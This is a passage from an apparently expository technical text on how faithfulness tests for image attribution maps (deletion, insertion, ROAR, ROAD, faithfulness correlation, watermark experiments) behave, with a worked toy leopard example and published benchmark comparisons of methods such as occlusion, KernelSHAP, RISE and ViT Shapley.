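1. Run the classifier on the full image.
2. Set the N highest-scoring pixels that remain to zero and run the classifier again.
3. Repeat until no pixels remain.
4. Plot the class probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

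The deletion test removes patches from most to least important and measures the area under the curve of the classifier's score, where a smaller area is better. Removing one patch at a time from a grid of 196 takes 197 forward passes. A variant, IROF, divides the image into regions, ranks them by their average attribution score and removes whole regions.

In the four-patch example, we can use the mean leopard probability over the five steps in place of the area. The Shapley values in bits rank the patches in the order flank, leg, face, cloth. Single-patch PMI ranks them face, flank, leg, cloth, if we break the tie between the spotted patches by patch number.

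| Patches removed | Shapley order | PMI order |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 0.259 | 0.844 |
| 3 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| mean | 0.511 | 0.622 |

No order has a lower mean than the Shapley order. The PMI order does slightly better at the first step, because removing the face alone lowers the probability a little and removing the flank alone doesn't. It does worse at the second step, because one spotted patch remains and still supplies all 3 points.

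PMI gives both spotted patches a score of zero, and the map doesn't show that they are redundant with each other. They still rank second and third in this picture because the only remaining patch has a negative score. In a real image with 196 patches, many of which score close to zero, a redundant pair could rank almost anywhere.

The whole curve matters, not just its beginning. In an experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that calls the test "pixel-flipping", Integrated Gradients gave by far the fastest initial drop but then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are small changes that fool a network, and notes that occlusion did not encounter them. A steep initial drop can therefore mean that a map highlights pixels where small changes fool the classifier, rather than most of the evidence it uses.

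### Do the top patches suffice?

Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the patches, highest scores first. A larger area under the curve is better. If both tests use the same filling, insertion produces the same images as deleting the lowest-scored patches first, because showing only the top 20 patches is the same as removing the bottom 176.

In the toy picture, the Shapley order has a mean insertion probability of 0.795 and the PMI order 0.714. The best possible order for insertion is flank, face, leg, cloth, with 0.802, since the leg adds nothing once the flank is visible. On deletion, where lower is better, that order scores 0.628, worse than PMI's 0.622, so no ranking of these four patches is the best on both tests.

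Two simpler measures check a fixed selection of patches instead of a whole ranking. Sufficiency is the full image's class probability minus the probability when only the selected patches are visible, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected patches disappear, so higher is better. They disagree about which two patches explain "leopard":

| Selected patches | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
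|---|---|---|
| flank and leg | −0.034 | 0.616 |
| flank and face | −0.071 | 0.032 |

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals are possible in general, because any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The researchers argue that "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, and that whoever chooses a test has to justify that choice by what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to know which patches to cover so that the classifier stops answering "leopard" needs comprehensiveness, while someone who wants the smallest picture that still produces that answer needs sufficiency.

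*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports the usual combined score (insertion minus deletion) and the Minimal Deletion Set, which is the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. For the toy leopard, that set is the flank and the leg.

### Are the scores the right size?

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores, so doubling the highest score doesn't affect either test. To test the sizes, we can remove many different sets of patches and compare each output change with the sum of the removed patches' scores. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines faithfulness this way:

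correlation, over sets S of a fixed size, between
(sum of the scores of the patches in S) and (output for the full image − output without S)

Faithfulness Correlation, which some software calls muFidelity, measures the correlation between the summed scores of randomly chosen sets of patches and the change in the output when each set is removed. Some papers, including *H-Sets* (2026), use the average score instead of the sum, which gives the same correlation if all sets have the same size. Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires the summed scores to equal the output change for every set of n patches. In practice, researchers usually compute the correlation over random sets of n patches, which makes it nearly the same test.

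For the leopard logit, the Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 0, and the occlusion scores are 0, 0, 2 and 0. Their correlations with the true changes are:

| Patches removed together | Shapley values | Occlusion scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Occlusion perfectly predicts the effect of removing a single patch, because it measures that effect directly, but it is useless for predicting the effect of removing three patches together. A reported correlation therefore means little without the number of patches removed at a time.

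A correlation also ignores scale, so it would be the same if every score in a map were ten times too large. Infidelity does depend on scale, because it is the average squared difference between the summed scores and the actual change. For pairs of patches in the toy picture, both maps have an infidelity of 1.5. Occlusion makes one large error, on the pair of spotted patches, and the Shapley values make four smaller ones. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) rescales each map to its best fit before computing infidelity, so its version doesn't test the absolute size of the scores either.

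A much weaker test checks only whether a map satisfies the efficiency axiom. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods built to satisfy the axiom pass trivially. In the toy picture, a map that assigned all 5 points of the leopard logit to the striped cloth would also pass.

### Localisation tests with a known answer

Another approach is to build images in which the right location is known. Researchers join four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and make an attribution map for one of the classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's photograph. A uniform map scores 25%, and so does a bright spot in the middle of the grid. With ordinary photographs, a central bright spot can score well because the object is usually near the centre.

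That problem can be severe. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared maps with object outlines on ImageNet photographs. A fixed bright spot at the centre, much like the control that Danese and colleagues used, did about as well as possible on the Pointing Game and beat every real method on two other localisation measures.

A grid, like a hand-drawn outline, shows where the class is, not what the classifier uses. A map that marks only the grass around the leopard gets a full score, even if the classifier relies on the spots. Many classifiers also combine information from the whole image, so a patch in a neighbouring photograph may affect the output, and a map that correctly shows this loses points. The classifier learned from single photographs, so it may respond differently to a grid. The test is still useful for finding maps that hardly depend on the chosen class, because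 these give each patch a similar score whichever class we choose.

An attribution method can locate the object well even when the sizes of its scores are wrong. Nishankar and colleagues tested a method that passes the logit backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, so its scores should add up to the logit. On five newer transformer designs for which the method lacks complete rules, the scores added up to zero on four and to about three times the logit on the fifth. But the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 80% to 98% of the images.

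### Does the test favour methods that resemble it?

Deletion has a problem that a perfect ranking procedure would not solve. It may be partly circular:

1. Deletion doesn't observe directly how much the classifier relies on a patch. It observes how the output changes when something else takes the patch's place.
2. That change depends on the filling as well as on the lost content.
3. Occlusion, Shapley values and similar methods compute their scores from images with fillings too.
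4. Scores computed with one filling predict the effects of that filling better than the effects of another.
5. A method can therefore win because it removes patches the way the test does, and not because its map describes the classifier better.

The ptarmigan example supports the second premise. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random masks in a comparison of attribution methods to show that deletion tests have the same problem. It concludes that the curve falls both because deleting pixels removes their information and because the remaining pixels form an unfamiliar image.

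*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) supports the fourth premise with a proof and an experiment. The proof concerns a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the test sets removed inputs to zero, occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients are all optimal. If it adds random noise instead, the optimal methods are two that use only the gradient.

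The ranking of inputs can depend on how they are changed, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, the first with a value of 0.1 and a weight of 4, and the second with a value of 1 and a weight of 1. Setting the first to zero changes the output by 0.4, and setting the second to zero changes it by 1, so the second ranks higher. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by an average of 2 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so the first ranks higher.

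Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 with fillings such as noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking varied greatly with the filling and was similarly unstable on a vision transformer. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but they don't consider it more reliable. About 80% of an insertion score comes from images that are far from anything in the training data, whereas most of a deletion score comes from fairly ordinary ones. They suspect that insertion mainly favours methods that make the image look normal again in as few steps as possible.

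Some developers of attribution methods accept that a method scores better when it resembles the test. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) expected its method to do well on insertion because it perturbs the image in much the same way as the test. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), a modified version of RISE improved on the original by 14% on ordinary deletion and by 25% on the paper's own modified deletion test. The larger gain on the modified test fits the objection, but it would also occur if that test were more sensitive.

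A method can also optimise the test score directly, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does with the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. The resulting patch order changes the output quickly under the chosen filling, so it correctly describes that experiment. Whether it describes anything more depends on how quickly the same order changes the output under other fillings, which the paper also measures.

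The objection applies less to maps that share a filling. In the toy test, hiding a patch removes its points both when we compute the scores and when we test them, so different fillings can't explain the gap between 0.511 and 0.622. The Shapley values do have an advantage, because they were computed from images with several patches hidden, like those in the test. But this hardly seems unfair, since the only way to find out that patches can replace each other is to hide them together.

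One response is to look for a neutral filling for the removed patches. According to Picard and colleagues, it would have to remove information while keeping the image similar to those the classifier was trained on, and none of the existing fillings they tried does both. The classifier often predicts some class confidently even when the image is nothing but filling. Picard and colleagues propose an artificial image that leaves the classifier's second-to-last layer at zero. This improves the trade-off between the two requirements, but it requires access to the network and a new filling for each classifier. A simpler option is to repeat the test with several fillings. If the ranking of two methods changes with the filling, the test hasn't shown that either is better.

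### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed another reply in 2019. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), lets a classifier get used to the altered images:

1. Make an attribution map for every image in the dataset, including the training images.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with a fixed value.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered training images.
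4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images and compare it with random removal.

If accuracy falls sharply, the map highlighted pixels that contain information about the class. The drop can't come from the images looking unfamiliar, because the new classifier has trained on images like them. By this standard, many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

But ROAR tests a different classifier from the one the map explains. Suppose the original classifier uses only the spots on a leopard's flank, and the map correctly marks the flank. ROAR removes the flank from every leopard image and trains a new classifier, which learns to use the leg and stays accurate, so the map appears to have failed. ROAR measures how much information about the class is left in the data, which may include information the original classifier never used.

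### Masks that give away the class

*Evaluating Feature Attribution* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies a second problem: the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. For example, if the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a good map marks the object, and the test removes it. The new classifier can then use the position of the hole to find the right class, so it stays accurate and the good map gets a bad score.

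They describe the problem with mutual information, written I. If M is the mask (the positions of the removed pixels), then

I(altered image; class) = I(altered image; class, given M) + I(M; class) − I(M; class, given the altered image)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third subtracts the part of the mask's information that can't be read from the altered image. With a fixed filling colour, the holes are easy to see, so the third term is close to zero and the mask's information counts almost in full.

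To measure this, the team trained a network on only the masks, without pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. The selector networks that encode a class in their choice of patches exploit the same kind of leak, but nobody trained the maps in this test to encode the class.

The remedy is to fill in the removed pixels in a way that is hard to detect. Each one is replaced by a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise, with the four direct neighbours weighted twice as heavily as the diagonal ones. The values of all the removed pixels are found together by solving a system of equations.

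The team then ranked eight attribution methods by removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. The table shows how well different versions of the test agreed, as rank correlations:

| Comparison | Fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| most relevant first against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.09 | 0.59 |
| the same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| with against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.14 | 0.86 |
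| with against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With the new way of filling in removed pixels, retraining hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods, so the ROAD paper recommends skipping it. ROAD took 42 seconds per method instead of the roughly 100 minutes needed with retraining.

Agreement between tests doesn't prove that they are right, since they can share an error. The eight methods were also variants of only two gradient-based methods, and the images were only 32 pixels wide. Averaging neighbours probably works best for scattered pixels. If the test removes a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, most of its pixels have no original neighbours, so averaging produces a smooth blur that a network could easily recognise as a removed patch.

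### Keeping patches instead of removing them

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) reassessed ROAR and identified another source of error, which it calls the sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the image, and these may still be useful for recognising the class.

Suppose the toy classifier is changed so that the cat face adds 1 to the leopard logit and 2 to the tiger logit. Removing the face then raises the leopard probability from 0.72 to 0.84, so the face gets a negative score for "leopard" even though it raises the leopard logit. But once the spots are gone from every leopard picture, the face is good evidence that the picture shows a cat and not a car. A classifier retrained on these pictures will use the face and remain fairly accurate, which makes the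 map look worse than it is.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels, removing the rest and retraining the classifier. If the map is good, accuracy after retraining should be high. This tests whether the map highlights influential features, but not whether it highlights every useful one. To save computing time, they replace full retraining with brief fine-tuning. The fastest version adjusts only the classifier's last layer and takes about a hundredth of the time of full retraining. It also stays closer to the classifier that the map explains, since the earlier layers don't change.

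The researchers compared three gradient-based methods on three small datasets by removing 90% of the pixels. With ROAR, all three methods did worse than random removal, and their ranking changed from one dataset to the next. With the new tests, Integrated Gradients came first every time, as the researchers expected from theory.

Using theory to judge a test is risky, because the test is supposed to check whether a method works in practice. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did hardly better than random for a transformer called Swin-T. Cai and colleagues blame this on the method rather than the test, and they offer plausible reasons, such as contributions that cancel out along the path from the blank image to the real one. But in their other experiment, they treat the same kind of conflict with theory as evidence against the test.

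When pixels are kept, their outline can also reveal the class, which would improve a map's score instead of lowering it. Rong and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The masks of one variant of Integrated Gradients revealed the most about the class. With a fixed filling, that variant ranked last of four when the test removed the most relevant pixels first, and best when it removed the least relevant ones first. Fine-tuning only the last layer makes it harder for the classifier to learn the class from the outline, but doesn't rule it out.

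None of these tests compared occlusion with patch-level Shapley values. The tests also need maps for thousands of training images, which makes them very hard to run on a method that takes thousands of passes per image.

### A correlation close to zero

Faithfulness Correlation remains popular. *H-Sets*, for example, reports that its method outperforms all its competitors on this measure. However, in September 2026, Nishankar and colleagues reported that the measure could not distinguish between attribution methods on current classifiers. They compared 14 existing methods and their own on ten architectures, mostly vision transformers, with 100 images each. Across 118 combinations of method and classifier, the average correlation ranged from −0.072 to 0.085. For a typical combination, the standard deviation across images was 0.23.

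They conclude that the results are indistinguishable from noise, which they attribute to the classifiers. Vision transformers are so robust to missing regions that removing important ones barely changes the logit, so there is little variation for the scores to correlate with.

However, 0.23 is too strict a comparison for an average over 100 images, which has a standard error of only about 0.023. An average of 0.085 is nearly four standard errors above zero. By chance alone, the highest average among 118 combinations would be about 0.06, so a few of the methods may do slightly better than chance on some classifiers. But a correlation of 0.085 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the output changes, so the measure is of little use for choosing a method and no use for checking a single map.

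The finding may also depend on what the test removes. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* uses the same evaluation software as Nishankar and colleagues but modifies it to perturb square patches instead of random sets of pixels, which are easier to guess from their surroundings. The paper notes that any perturbation introduces its own bias, so its scores apply only to the protocol it used.

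Nishankar and colleagues instead check whether the scores add up to the logit and how well they agree with sampled Shapley values over image regions. The second check makes sense for fast methods that aim to approximate Shapley values, but it can't show whether Shapley values are better than occlusion, because it uses Shapley values as the correct answer.

### Planted watermarks

A further way to test maps is to control what the classifier learns. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs and trained convolutional networks on three versions of the dataset:

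- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a clue to the class.
- In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it was no clue at all.
- In the third version, no image had it.

The networks trained on confounded data used the watermark as a clue. Their score for separating cats from dogs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on similarly confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. A map that shows what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark much more weight in these networks than in those trained on balanced data.

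The team tested five methods that use gradients or pass scores backwards through the network. In all three versions, the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was there and about the average when it wasn't. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the network had learned from confounded or balanced data explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, behaved much like the attribution methods.

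Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges, rather than usefulness for the task. This casts doubt on how much the horse classifier's map revealed, since the map might have marked the copyright watermark even if the classifier had learned nothing from it.

However, a feature can influence a classifier without being useful for the task. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on test images where the watermark was more common on dogs. The watermark evidently changed their outputs, so a faithful map of those networks should give it some importance too. The experiment shows that these maps can't be used to distinguish a learned shortcut from a distraction, but it doesn't show how much of the watermark's importance was unwarranted.

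The team's second experiment is harder to explain this way. They inverted the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but for three of the five methods the watermark now mostly lowered the area's importance. One likely reason is the choice of reference image. If Integrated Gradients starts from an image of all zeros, that image is black under the original code and white under the inverted one. A bright watermark differs much more from black than from white. The map then depends on the reference image, just as an occlusion score depends on what fills the hidden patch.

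The study used only one type of convolutional network and did not include occlusion or Shapley values computed by hiding patches. These methods might do better, because their scores depend on how the output changes when the watermark is hidden, not on how bright the pixels are. The same design could test this, since covering the watermark should shift the output strongly towards "cat" in a network that treats it as a sign of a dog, and much less in a network trained on balanced data.

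## How the methods compare in published tests

Most published rankings of attribution methods come from papers that introduce a new method, and each paper chooses its own classifiers, fillings and tests. Danese and colleagues also rank their own method, WaFR, but their benchmark is useful for comparing occlusion with Shapley estimators because it runs occlusion and several of these estimators on the same images.

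### Thirteen methods on the same photographs

The team took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and explained the logit of the network's predicted class. The main comparison used ResNet-50 and VGG16. The team compared WaFR with 12 other methods, all of which remove parts of the image, and mostly ran them with the settings their inventors recommend.

Those settings require very different numbers of forward passes. Occlusion covers 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels, which takes 50 passes. KernelSHAP uses 1,002 passes for its 50 regions. PartitionSHAP, the SHAP package's method of repeatedly halving the picture, uses 5,000. RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the classifier's output, uses 8,000 passes on ResNet-50 and 4,000 on VGG16. WaFR uses 1,024 passes.

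The deletion and insertion tests changed 1% of the pixels at a time. MuFidelity here is the rank correlation between summed scores and output changes. The last column gives the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph in a grid of four, averaged over both networks. Higher is better for every measure except deletion.

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 muFidelity | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 muFidelity | Grid share |
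|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.152 | 0.352 | −0.050 | 0.090 | 0.239 | −0.043 | 0.250 |
| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.655 | 0.310 | 0.107 | 0.615 | 0.440 | 0.655 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.382 | 0.115 | 0.675 | 0.386 | 0.280 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.397 | 0.117 | 0.557 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.494 | 0.051 | 0.659 | 0.533 | 0.748 |
| WaFR | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.537 | 0.049 | 0.640 | 0.570 | 0.905 |

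PartitionSHAP and WaFR are far ahead on deletion and lead on muFidelity, while RISE has the highest insertion scores. PartitionSHAP fills hidden regions with a blur, whereas the deletion test sets pixels to zero, so its lead on deletion doesn't come from using the same fill as the test. WaFR gets similar results with a fifth as many passes. However, the team tuned two of WaFR's weights on other ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, an advantage the other methods didn't have.

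### Why a random map can beat occlusion

On ResNet-50, the random map scores better on deletion than occlusion does. On VGG16, it also beats RISE and KernelSHAP. The three methods' maps are unlikely to contain less information about the classifier than random numbers do, so the shape of the removed area is a more likely cause.

The random map seems to give each pixel its own random score, since its results on the localisation tests hardly vary. Deleting a tenth of the pixels in random order leaves small holes all over the picture, which damages every feature the network could use. If the deletion follows an occlusion map instead, it removes about five of the 49 squares and leaves the rest of the picture intact, so the network can often still recognise it.

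Insertion reverses the advantage, favoring the occlusion map over the random map. The test starts with a blurred copy of the image. Following the occlusion map restores whole squares that may contain an eye or an ear, while following the random map only scatters sharp pixels over the blur.

The benchmark's other control, the bright spot in the middle of every picture, is smooth, and its scores support this explanation. It does worse than the random map on deletion (0.194 on ResNet-50 and 0.169 on VGG16) but much better on insertion (0.576 and 0.507). Objects are usually near the middle, which partly explains the insertion scores, but that should have helped on deletion too.

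Shape doesn't fully explain the differences between methods. Danese and colleagues also ran ROAD, which fills the removed pixels from their neighbours, on WaFR and seven rivals. On ResNet-50, where lower is again better, occlusion still came last with 0.266, against 0.148 for PartitionSHAP and 0.139 for WaFR. Occlusion's large squares and its failure to detect redundant evidence may both contribute to its poor score.

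### What the grid scores depend on

The team built the grids from photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. It tested six methods, including occlusion, KernelSHAP and WaFR, on 500 grids per network. It tested the other seven, including RISE and PartitionSHAP, on only 100 because they are slower.

RISE has the best insertion scores in the table, but its grid share of 0.280 is barely above chance. RISE averages masks weighted by the classifier's output, so its scores tend to be positive everywhere, and the irrelevant photographs receive a large part of the total attribution. Danese and colleagues point out that such measures depend on where a method's zero point lies. On VisA, a set of industrial defect photographs, only 0.021 of RISE's positive attribution fell inside the box around the defect. When the team kept just the top 0.1% of pixels, the share rose to 0.585,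 although the pixel ranking had not changed.

WaFR gains little from this effect. On large images, it keeps positive scores only for regions that its search selected. Keeping the other positive scores lowers its grid share on ResNet-50 only from 0.915 to 0.911. WaFR's lead on the grids comes from the search. Without it, the share is 0.785, below KernelSHAP's 0.872.

### Occlusion against KernelSHAP

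KernelSHAP uses twenty times as many passes as occlusion in this benchmark but isn't clearly more faithful. On ResNet-50, KernelSHAP does better on deletion and muFidelity and about equally well on insertion. On VGG16, occlusion does better on all three metrics. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the two methods have almost the same muFidelity, 0.217 for occlusion and 0.213 for KernelSHAP.

These results don't isolate the effect of Shapley averaging, because the two methods also use different regions and different fillings. A rerun removed one of these differences by using WaFR's filling for both methods, which replaces a region with blocks of average colour. The images came from two industrial datasets, VisA and Real-IAD, and from crops around tumours in tissue slides. The scores below are WaFR's scores minus its reported leads. "Separation" measures how well a map distinguishes the marked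 region from its surroundings, where 0.5 is chance.

| Images | Share inside the box, occlusion | Share inside the box, KernelSHAP | Separation, occlusion | Separation, KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisA | 0.291 | 0.190 | 0.724 | 0.794 |
| Real-IAD | 0.348 | 0.249 | 0.814 | 0.877 |
| Tumour crops | 0.187 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.701 |

KernelSHAP is better at separation on all three sets, while occlusion puts a larger share of its positive scores inside the box on two of them. On VisA, which method separates better depends on the filling. With their usual fillings, occlusion scores 0.759 and KernelSHAP 0.690, the reverse of the order in the table.

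Another experiment shows how the filling affects occlusion alone. The team removed single patches of 14 by 14 pixels from ImageNet photographs and measured the change in ResNet-50's logit. With a grey filling, 22.4% of background patches changed the logit more than the median patch on the object did. A blur reduced this to 18.5%, and blocks of average colour to 16.2%. Some of those background patches may matter to the network, but the photographs and the classifier were the same each time, so they can't explain the difference between fillings.

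Danese and colleagues also compared methods at roughly equal numbers of forward passes, using artificial images, tumour crops and, for a few methods, Real-IAD, but not ImageNet photographs. The target in the artificial images is a checkerboard. The researchers kept only images whose prediction changed correctly when the checkerboard was absent, so a map that highlights the checkerboard also highlights the evidence for the prediction. The table shows how often WaFR's highest-scoring pixel fell on the target and how far behind each other method was.

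| Images | Width in pixels | WaFR's passes | WaFR's hit rate | Occlusion behind by | KernelSHAP behind by | RISE behind by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 512 | 175 | 0.996 | 0.530 | 0.831 | 0.018 |
| Artificial | 2,048 | 220 | 0.996 | 0.760 | 0.924 | 0.263 |
| Artificial | 8,192 | 195 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.750 |
| Tumour crops | 512 | 316 | 0.566 | 0.013 | 0.075 | 0.383 |
| Tumour crops | 2,048 | 407 | 0.636 | 0.264 | 0.332 | 0.485 |
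| Tumour crops | 8,192 | 559 | 0.520 | 0.235 | 0.311 | 0.300 |

In every row, occlusion comes closer to WaFR than KernelSHAP does. PartitionSHAP did well on photographs with 5,000 passes, but it was 0.770 behind on the smallest artificial images, where it had only about 175 passes.

WaFR does best on large images because its search can narrow down to small squares. With 195 passes, occlusion has to divide an image 8,192 pixels wide into squares nearly 600 pixels wide, while the checkerboards are at most 256 pixels wide. More passes would probably not have helped the other methods much, since the localisation scores of KernelSHAP and RISE on images 2,048 pixels wide barely changed between 512 and 2,048 passes.

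Each image in the artificial test contains a single target, which suits occlusion and WaFR's search because neither has to deal with redundant evidence. Hit rates also don't measure how well the rest of the map ranks the patches.

### Trained explainers on transformers

In 2022, Covert and colleagues tested ViT Shapley, their trained explainer, on vision transformers with 196 patches. They compared it with methods including single-patch occlusion, RISE and LRP, which passes the class score backwards through the network. The table gives averages over 1,000 images from ImageNette and from MURA, a set of bone X-rays from which they used only abnormal cases.

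| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |
| Occlusion | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |

ViT Shapley comes first in every column. Occlusion beats the random order on both tests, unlike in the ImageNet benchmark. Here the random order also masks whole patches, and the team had fine-tuned the classifier on masked images, so scattered holes give the random order no advantage.

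The paper also reports correlations between the summed scores of a set of patches and the change in the output, over sets of all sizes. On ImageNette, ViT Shapley scored 0.711, RISE 0.704 and occlusion 0.140. The high values are less impressive than they look, because a map can get a high correlation just because the sets differ in size. If all the scores in a map are positive, a larger set has a larger sum, and hiding more patches usually lowers the probability regardless of the map. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, reached 0.703 although it did about as badly as a random order on deletion and insertion.

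The results for classes that aren't in the picture fit this explanation. Hiding more of the picture tends to make those classes more probable, and the correlations for RISE and SmoothGrad fall to about −0.68. ViT Shapley still scores 0.672, so its maps distinguish between classes. When the team used sets of a fixed size instead, occlusion did best on large sets and ViT Shapley did best overall.

ViT Shapley also performed best on smaller and larger transformers and on a classifier trained with masks from the start. But when Covert and colleagues retrained the classifier on images without the highest-scoring patches, several other methods outperformed ViT Shapley. The team attributes this to the positions of the deleted patches, which can reveal the class. Without position codes in the retrained network, ViT Shapley again performed best when only a few patches were missing.

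In 2025, Naouar and colleagues compared SALVAGE with ViT Shapley, RISE and eight other methods. They used a newer transformer, DINOv2, and four datasets: ImageNette, MURA, a set of pet photographs and a set of white blood cell images. Their main measure is insertion minus deletion, in percentage points, on which a random order scores 0.

| Method | Pets | ImageNette | MURA | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
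| SALVAGE | 68.5 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| ViT Shapley | 61.1 (3rd) | 40.3 (2nd) | 65.3 (2nd) | 57.4 (2nd) |
| RISE | 63.7 (2nd) | 22.9 (8th) | 56.5 (3rd) | 20.7 (9th) |
| Best of the other eight | 52.0 | 32.0 | 25.3 | 48.1 |

SALVAGE ranks first on all four datasets. RISE ranks well below the top three on ImageNette and blood cells, although the paper describes it as one of the three best methods. Most of SALVAGE's advantage over RISE and ViT Shapley appears when the most important patches are removed. All three find a small group of patches that is enough for the prediction, but SALVAGE seems to find more of the remaining evidence.

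A second measure takes the sizes of the scores into account by choosing patches at random, with higher-scoring patches more likely to be chosen. SALVAGE has a larger relative lead on this measure, scoring 14.9 on ImageNette against 7.5 for the next best method. ViT Shapley drops to fourth place on the pet photographs. But SALVAGE chooses its training masks in much the same way, so the test may favour it. The comparison did not include occlusion or KernelSHAP.

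### Results that recur and results that reverse

In all three papers, the best methods that hide many patches together beat occlusion or the other baselines on removal tests. But hiding many patches isn't enough by itself, as KernelSHAP's results on VGG16 show.

Deletion also separates the leading methods more clearly than insertion does. On ImageNette, ViT Shapley beat occlusion by 0.226 on deletion but by only 0.016 on insertion, where a random order scored 0.951. Insertion scores have little room to improve when a transformer can recognise an object from a few patches.

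RISE's weakness on the grids also appears in Naouar and colleagues' tests on pet photographs, where only 30.1% of its attribution fell on the animal, against 30.0% for random maps. It still came second in their main test on those photographs, so its patch order can be useful even when its heatmap locates the object about as poorly as a random map.

Other rankings depend on the setting:

| Methods | One result | The opposite result |
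|---|---|---|
| PartitionSHAP and ShapBPT, deletion | PartitionSHAP ahead on ResNet-50, 0.066 to 0.125 | ShapBPT ahead on the transformer DeiT-B/16, 0.209 to 0.248 |
| RISE and ViT Shapley, main SALVAGE test | RISE ahead on pets, 63.7 to 61.1 | ViT Shapley ahead on ImageNette, 40.3 to 22.9 |
| Occlusion and KernelSHAP, separation on VisA | occlusion ahead with the usual fillings, 0.759 to 0.690 | KernelSHAP ahead with a shared filling, 0.794 to 0.724 |
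| WaFR and single-patch occlusion, tissue slides | WaFR ahead on separating tumour from other tissue, 0.939 to 0.561 | occlusion ahead on deletion, 0.539 to 0.562 |

The slide results come from ten slides with tumours, nine of which were used in the deletion test. Testing every patch separately took a median of 18,299 passes, compared with 200 for WaFR. With both methods, the highest-scoring patch was in the tumour on every slide. Occlusion probably separates tumour from other tissue so poorly because many tumour patches are interchangeable, so removing one changes the output little. It can still find the few patches that affect the output most, which are the ones that matter for deletion.

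Scores are also lower on transformers. WaFR's muFidelity falls from 0.537 on ResNet-50 to 0.343 on ViT-B/16 and 0.208 on DeiT-B/16. PartitionSHAP reaches 0.225 on DeiT-B/16, but on a smaller set of images. The drop fits Nishankar and colleagues' explanation that transformers react little to missing regions, although the correlations are still well above zero.

### The comparison that is missing

No published test appears to compare logit, odds, PMI and Shapley scores with the same removal method, classifier and number of passes. PMI beat KernelSHAP in Yi and colleagues' deletion test, but PMI used its own learned fillings.

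With one fixed filling, the probability drop, weight of evidence and PMI rank individual patches in the same order, so all three would get the same deletion and insertion scores. Only the logit change, the logit difference and information gain could score differently.

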